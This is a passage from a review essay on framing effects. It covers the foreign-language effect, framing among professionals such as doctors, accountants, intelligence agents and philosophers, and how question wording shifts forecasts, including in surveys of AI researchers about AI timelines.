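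A recent experiment extended the question to outcomes whose exact odds are unknown, which are more common in ordinary life. Italian speakers responded to moral dilemmas in which each action either "will" or "might" have its stated consequences. They also chose between staying with a familiar option and trying one that might turn out better. The choices of the 334 people analyzed did not differ significantly between Italian and English in either kind of problem.

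### Emotion, reflection or noise

Keysar and colleagues thought weaker emotion was perhaps the most important cause of the foreign-language effect. This would explain why the effect seems weak or absent when a bias has little to do with emotion. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, ran six studies on two such biases: judging a decision by how it turned out (outcome bias) and judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype. Using a foreign language reduced neither. It also made no difference when they added emotional content to the problems, so a foreign language may help only when emotion causes the bias rather than merely accompanying it.

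Direct measures of feeling fit this account less well. In the first of the two online experiments, people rated their second language as less emotional than their native one, yet the frame affected them just as much in both. In the experiment with uncertain outcomes, people reported more distress in the foreign language than in their native one. That result may be partly an artefact of the questionnaire. If "upset" sounds milder to an Italian speaker than its Italian equivalent, the same feeling could get a higher rating in English.

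More reflection is a weaker explanation for the effect of a foreign language. Costa and colleagues found no improvement in a foreign language on the cognitive reflection test, which should show any increase in reflection clearly because its questions have no emotional content. Even if a foreign language did make people more reflective, LeBoeuf and Shafir's results give little reason to expect that this would protect someone who sees only one frame.

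Noise probably isn't the main explanation either. Besides the evidence from Keysar's third Spanish condition, Costa and colleagues gave 300 students a list of ten choices between two lotteries, in which the second lottery became steadily more attractive. A consistent person switches to it once and does not switch back. In Spanish, their native language, 24% of students were inconsistent, compared with 12% in English. If the foreign language had mainly made people careless, more students should have been inconsistent in English than in Spanish.

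The amount of text also seems to matter. *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust* (Korn, Heekeren and Oganian, 2018) used a version of the keep-or-lose money task from De Martino's brain-imaging study, with a pie chart for the gamble and very few words. It analysed the choices of 442 German speakers, who each answered some trials in German and others in English or French. The gap between the frames was 18 to 21 points in German and 18 points in the foreign languages. People responded more slowly in the foreign language, so they did notice the change.

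Korn and colleagues also describe an experiment with Thai speakers (Winskel and others, 2016) in which reading in English reduced the framing effect in the disease problem and in a wordy financial problem, but not in the money task. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the foreign-language effect is strongest where both emotion and language are central, and often absent from sparse financial tasks. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the two large online experiments found no such effect with a fully worded disease problem.

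A foreign language may also shrink the framing effect by changing how people interpret the numbers, without changing their emotions or how much they deliberate. Mandel found the effect only among people who read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". People reading in a foreign language may take the number more literally and infer less from what the sentence leaves out. Researchers could test this by asking people in both languages what they took the number to mean. Checking the translation would not reveal the difference, because an accurate translation is as ambiguous as the original.

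### Costs, and who could use it

Feelings that distort some judgments may improve others. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* reports that people who read about queue-jumping or serious crimes in a foreign language judge them less wrong or less severe. They also judge selfish lies more acceptable but white lies less acceptable, which suggests a weaker sense of social norms, not just greater leniency. Illnesses described in a foreign language seem less serious and less painful, and hazards such as nuclear power seem less risky. Someone choosing a treatment might welcome feeling calmer, but not if the calm comes from underestimating the disease.

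The effects on behaviour are harder to predict. In some experiments, people cheated less in a foreign language when they could earn money by misreporting the roll of a die, but other researchers found no consistent difference. In Hong Kong, people who read about COVID-19 vaccines in English were more willing to be vaccinated than those who read in Chinese, apparently because they trusted the English information more. Changing the language can introduce associations like this, which do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

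Treating the foreign-language answer as the corrected one also has a more basic problem. A faithful translation describes the same options, so by the principle of invariance it should lead to the same choice. In Costa's combined data, however, 45% of people chose the sure option in the loss frame in their native language and 57% did so in a foreign one. The gap between the frames was narrower in the foreign language, but the choice depended on which language people used.

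Only people who know a second language well enough to understand the problem, but have not used it so much that it feels like their first, can use this method. The limits of that range are unclear. Emotional distance should fade as people become fluent, yet the meta-analysis of 91 experiments found no significant relation between proficiency and the size of the effect, and Circi and colleagues found none for moral dilemmas. They did find that the similarity between the two languages mattered. Most experiments used people's ratings of their own ability, and averages for whole groups, so a real relation could easily have gone unnoticed.

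Timing also limits the method. The people in Keysar's experiments received the problem in the foreign language from the start, whereas a patient who hears "a 10% chance of dying" in her native language has already encountered the frame by the time she can translate the sentence. An organisation that can choose the language of its briefing papers is better placed to try the method, provided that its staff read that language well enough not to miss anything important.

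## Experts and forecasters

Doctors, accountants and intelligence officers weigh risks for a living, so the wording of a problem might affect them less than it affects students. Even if it affects them just as much, reflecting on the problem or using a foreign language might still reduce the effect.

### Physicians, accountants and intelligence agents

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read a survival frame, in which 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients live through the treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. Others read a mortality frame,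 which gave the same outcomes as numbers of deaths.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Amos Tversky, who was one of the researchers, and Daniel Kahneman report that 18% of people chose radiation over surgery in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The 18% and 44% figures combine all the groups, but the framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than among patients. The physicians were choosing for themselves in an imaginary case, so the experiment doesn't show how they would advise a patient. It does suggest that they didn't routinely convert survival rates into death rates before choosing, though this would have been easy.

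Accountants should find the arithmetic easier still. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 certified public accountants, who averaged 11 years' experience, with 648 students. In a within-subjects design, each person answered a disease problem in one frame and a business problem in the other. The change of story made it hard to notice that the second problem reworded the first. The instructions stated that every number was exact, which should have discouraged people from reading "200" as "at least 200".

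The students chose the gamble 30% of the time in the gain frame and 65% in the loss frame. The accountants chose it 42% and 78% of the time. The accountants were more willing to gamble and more confident in their choices, but their framing effect was almost identical, at 36 percentage points compared with 35. Both groups showed a slightly smaller effect on the business problem than on the disease problem, so the accountants' familiarity with business gave them no extra protection.

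Just over half of the accountants took the sure option in one problem and the gamble in the other. Of these, 113 switched in the direction the framing effect predicts and 20 in the opposite direction. Different attitudes to risk in business and medicine can't explain this imbalance, because the researchers varied which story appeared in which frame.

Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone the three-question cognitive reflection test. The table shows the framing effect, in percentage points, at each score.

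| Correct answers | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 33 |
| 1 | 38 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 56 |
| 3 | 44 | 25 |

The framing effect was larger among students with higher scores. The accountants showed no clear trend, and each of their figures comes from only about 50 to 80 people. These results give no sign that reflection reliably reduces the framing effect, but it would be premature to conclude that reflection makes it worse.

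One reason may be that calculation doesn't settle the disease problem, since the programmes are equal on average. Calculation seems to have influenced the accountants when one option was worth more. In another problem, they could take $1 million for sure or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $390,000 more on average, and 55% of the accountants chose it, compared with the 42% who gambled in the gain frame.

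Intelligence agents may be more susceptible to framing than students. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave agents, students and older college graduates 30 risky-choice problems framed as gains or losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The graduates seemed to fall between the other two groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*.

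This result comes from only 36 agents, all from one unnamed federal agency (Medical Xpress, 2013). Asking each agent 30 questions measures those 36 people more precisely but doesn't make them more representative of the profession. Agents also differ from students in age and in their reasons for choosing the job, so experience may not explain the difference in results. The accountants, a much larger group, were about as susceptible as students, and it seems safer to expect the same of other professions.

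### How experience could strengthen the effect

Valerie Reyna, who led the studies of accountants and agents, expected experienced people to show framing effects. Her fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store a problem in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact numbers, while the others are gists, which simplify the numbers to different degrees. People tend to rely on the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

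The two programmes in the disease problem tie on the exact numbers. They also tie on a moderately detailed gist, since one saves fewer people with a higher probability and the other saves more with a lower one. Only the simplest gist, the contrast between "some" and "none", separates them, and it favours the sure programme when outcomes are framed as gains and the gamble when they are framed as losses.

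Reyna (2018) argues in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that people rely more on gist as they grow up and as they gain experience in a field. An experienced doctor, for example, might focus on whether an operation could kill a patient rather than whether the risk is 2% or 3%. This is often sensible, because exact figures can distract from what matters. The framing effect would then be a side effect of a useful skill, and neither numeracy nor reflection would necessarily remove it.

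Studies of children support this theory. When researchers show the odds on spinners and offer toys as prizes, young children choose roughly according to the average payoff. Young children who receive five toys and then lose two treat the result as a gain of three, while older children begin to treat it as a loss. Framing effects therefore grow as children get better at arithmetic. But a child changes much more in becoming an adult than a student does in becoming an accountant. If professional experience increased the effect in the same way, the accountants should probably have shown more of it than the students, but they didn't.

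Other experiments test the gist explanation by removing parts of the gamble's description. Removing "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" and its counterpart in the loss frame also removes the contrast between "some" and "none", and the framing effect typically disappears. Removing the other half of the gamble makes the effect larger. DeKay points out that a rival theory, in which people compare how favourable the descriptions sound, predicts much the same results. According to this theory, the sure option sounds purely good in the gain frame and purely bad in the loss frame, while the gamble sounds mixed in both. Neither theory explains why a framing effect remained in his experiments when the descriptions were complete. The gist explanation for why expertise fails to help is plausible but not established.

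### Reflection among philosophers and leaders

Philosophers are trained to examine arguments and to notice when two descriptions mean the same thing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. After two trolley dilemmas, each person answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One of the two problems described people who would "be saved" and the other described people who would "die".

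In a between-subjects comparison using only the first of these two answers, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version, a gap of 47 points. Among the other academics, the gap was 40 points, from 43% to 83%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from about −3 to 17 points, so philosophers are unlikely to have resisted the framing much better than the other academics.

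Half of the participants also received instructions to reflect by considering arguments against their first inclination and "different ways of describing the case", and they had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. The instructions slowed people down, from a median of 45 seconds to 77 on the first problem, but didn't detectably reduce the framing effect. By a rough calculation, the experiment would very probably have detected a fall from 43 points to 26, but it could have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers also couldn't check whether people had restated the problem to themselves.

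Knowing about framing didn't seem to help either. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects and 13% claimed expertise in them, but neither group was detectably less affected. The finding for those who claimed expertise rests on only about 65 people.

The answers to the second problem were closer to an even split, as if people were partly carrying over their first choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir found something similar among students, whose later answers became more consistent although the first frame had already influenced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat the more even split as evidence against the "at least" reading. If the sentence meant "at least 200", it should have influenced people equally whether it came first or second.

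The study of leaders looks more encouraging, but it measured only consistency. *Individual differences in need for cognition and decision-making competence among leaders* (Carnevale, Inbar and Lerner, 2011) tested 161 people attending executive courses at Harvard, most of them from American government or the military. They averaged 14 years in leadership positions. Each leader rated both versions of several problems, and a smaller difference between the ratings meant greater resistance to framing.

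Leaders with a higher need for cognition were more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The p-value of 0.04 is also weak evidence, because Carnevale and colleagues tested need for cognition against four skills. Many leaders said they had calculated expected values. This can help a lot on a rating scale, because someone who finds that the options are equal on average can choose the middle of the scale both times. It helps less when someone must pick one programme.

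The leaders were also more consistent than 360 residents of the Pittsburgh area who had taken the same test, by about half a standard deviation. However, 75% of the leaders had a postgraduate degree, compared with about 10% of the residents, so education could explain the difference as easily as leadership. The measure also counts any difference between a person's two ratings as susceptibility to framing, even if it runs opposite to what framing predicts, so some of the leaders' advantage may have come from answering more carefully.

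These two studies tested reflection and the enjoyment of thinking. There is little comparable evidence on foreign languages, because Keysar and the researchers who followed him mostly tested students and online volunteers.

### How wording can change a forecast

A forecaster usually gives a probability instead of choosing between a sure option and a gamble. A framing effect therefore shows up as inconsistent answers to two differently worded questions about the same belief.

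The simplest way to check forecasters for a framing effect is to ask complementary questions. Suppose researchers ask 100 forecasters for the probability that a ceasefire will last until the end of the year, and their average answer is 70%. They ask another 100 for the probability that it will break down by then, and the average is 45%. Since the ceasefire must either last or break down, the second group's answer implies a 55% chance that it will last. The framing effect is the difference between 70% and 55%, or 15 percentage points.

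As with the disease problem, the check is much weaker if the same person answers both questions in a row, because someone who has just written 70% can subtract it from 100 and write 30%.

Carnevale and colleagues included a check of this kind in their study of leaders. They compared estimates of the chance of having a car accident with estimates of the chance of driving without one, risks over one year with risks over five, and the risk of dying in a terrorist attack with the risk of dying from any cause. The last two comparisons test logical order instead of equivalence, because the first risk in each pair can't be higher than the second. The leaders again scored better than the Pittsburgh residents (0.84 compared with 0.70). Need for cognition didn't predict this consistency (r = −0.13, not statistically significant).

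Questions about timing can also have two equivalent forms. A fixed-date question asks how likely an event is by a given year, such as 2040, and a fixed-probability question asks for the year by which the event will be 50% likely. Anyone who answers "2040" to the second question should answer "50%" to the first. If separate groups give answers that imply different dates, the form of the question has affected the forecast.

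Whether people answer in percentages or odds matters most for very small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance may hesitate to write "0.01%" and put 1% instead, which is 100 times higher. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Another group saw the odds of some other rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was below one in a million, though some of this difference probably comes from the examples rather than the format.

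### What forecasting tournaments measured

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. It called the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". It also tested a short course that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

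These results concern accuracy, which the project measured with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect accuracy under every wording would show no framing effect, so the more accurate forecasters are, the smaller their framing effect can be. However, the Brier score is a poor way to detect framing effects.

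If the ceasefire really has a 62.5% chance of lasting, someone who says 62.5% would get an average score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234, over many such questions. People who say 70% or 55% are each wrong by 7.5 points, which adds 0.075² to the average and makes it 0.240. The 15-point framing effect would worsen their scores by only about 2%. Researchers also can't tell whether the wording caused the error if a tournament asks everyone the question in the same words.

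Mellers tested superforecasters for a related bias, insensitivity to the length of time a question covers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary forecasters gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. If the risk were the same in each three-month period, a 15% chance over three months would become 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, over six. The superforecasters came fairly close to this, while the ordinary forecasters' estimates barely changed when the time doubled.

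This is good evidence that superforecasters pay attention to what a question asks. However, the two questions here should have different answers, whereas a framing test uses questions that should have the same answer. The project's best-known findings don't show whether superforecasters would give consistent answers about a ceasefire "lasting" and "breaking down", or choose the same disease programme in both frames.

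### Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasts by AI researchers show how much wording can affect people who know a subject well but may have little practice at forecasting. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

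The two questions aren't strictly equivalent, but an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and the same researchers might now give quite different dates, but this doesn't affect the comparison because both groups answered at the same time.

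The survey also used fixed-date questions, which gave a year and asked for a probability, and fixed-probability questions, which did the reverse. As in earlier surveys by the same team, researchers tended to predict later dates when answering fixed-date questions. This is closer to a true framing effect, since both types measure the same belief. Anyone quoting a single date from such a survey should check which type of question produced it, or whether it combines several.

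No published study seems to have tested whether a foreign language, or instructions to reflect, would make forecasters less sensitive to wording. Vives and colleagues found that a foreign language didn't stop people from judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, which is a reason to doubt it would help much with forecasts. Asking a question in both wordings seems more promising. A forecaster who answers 70% to one wording and 55% to the other can average them, while someone choosing between two disease programmes can't average the options. The two estimates need to be independent, so a team would do better to give each wording to a different member than to ask one person for both.
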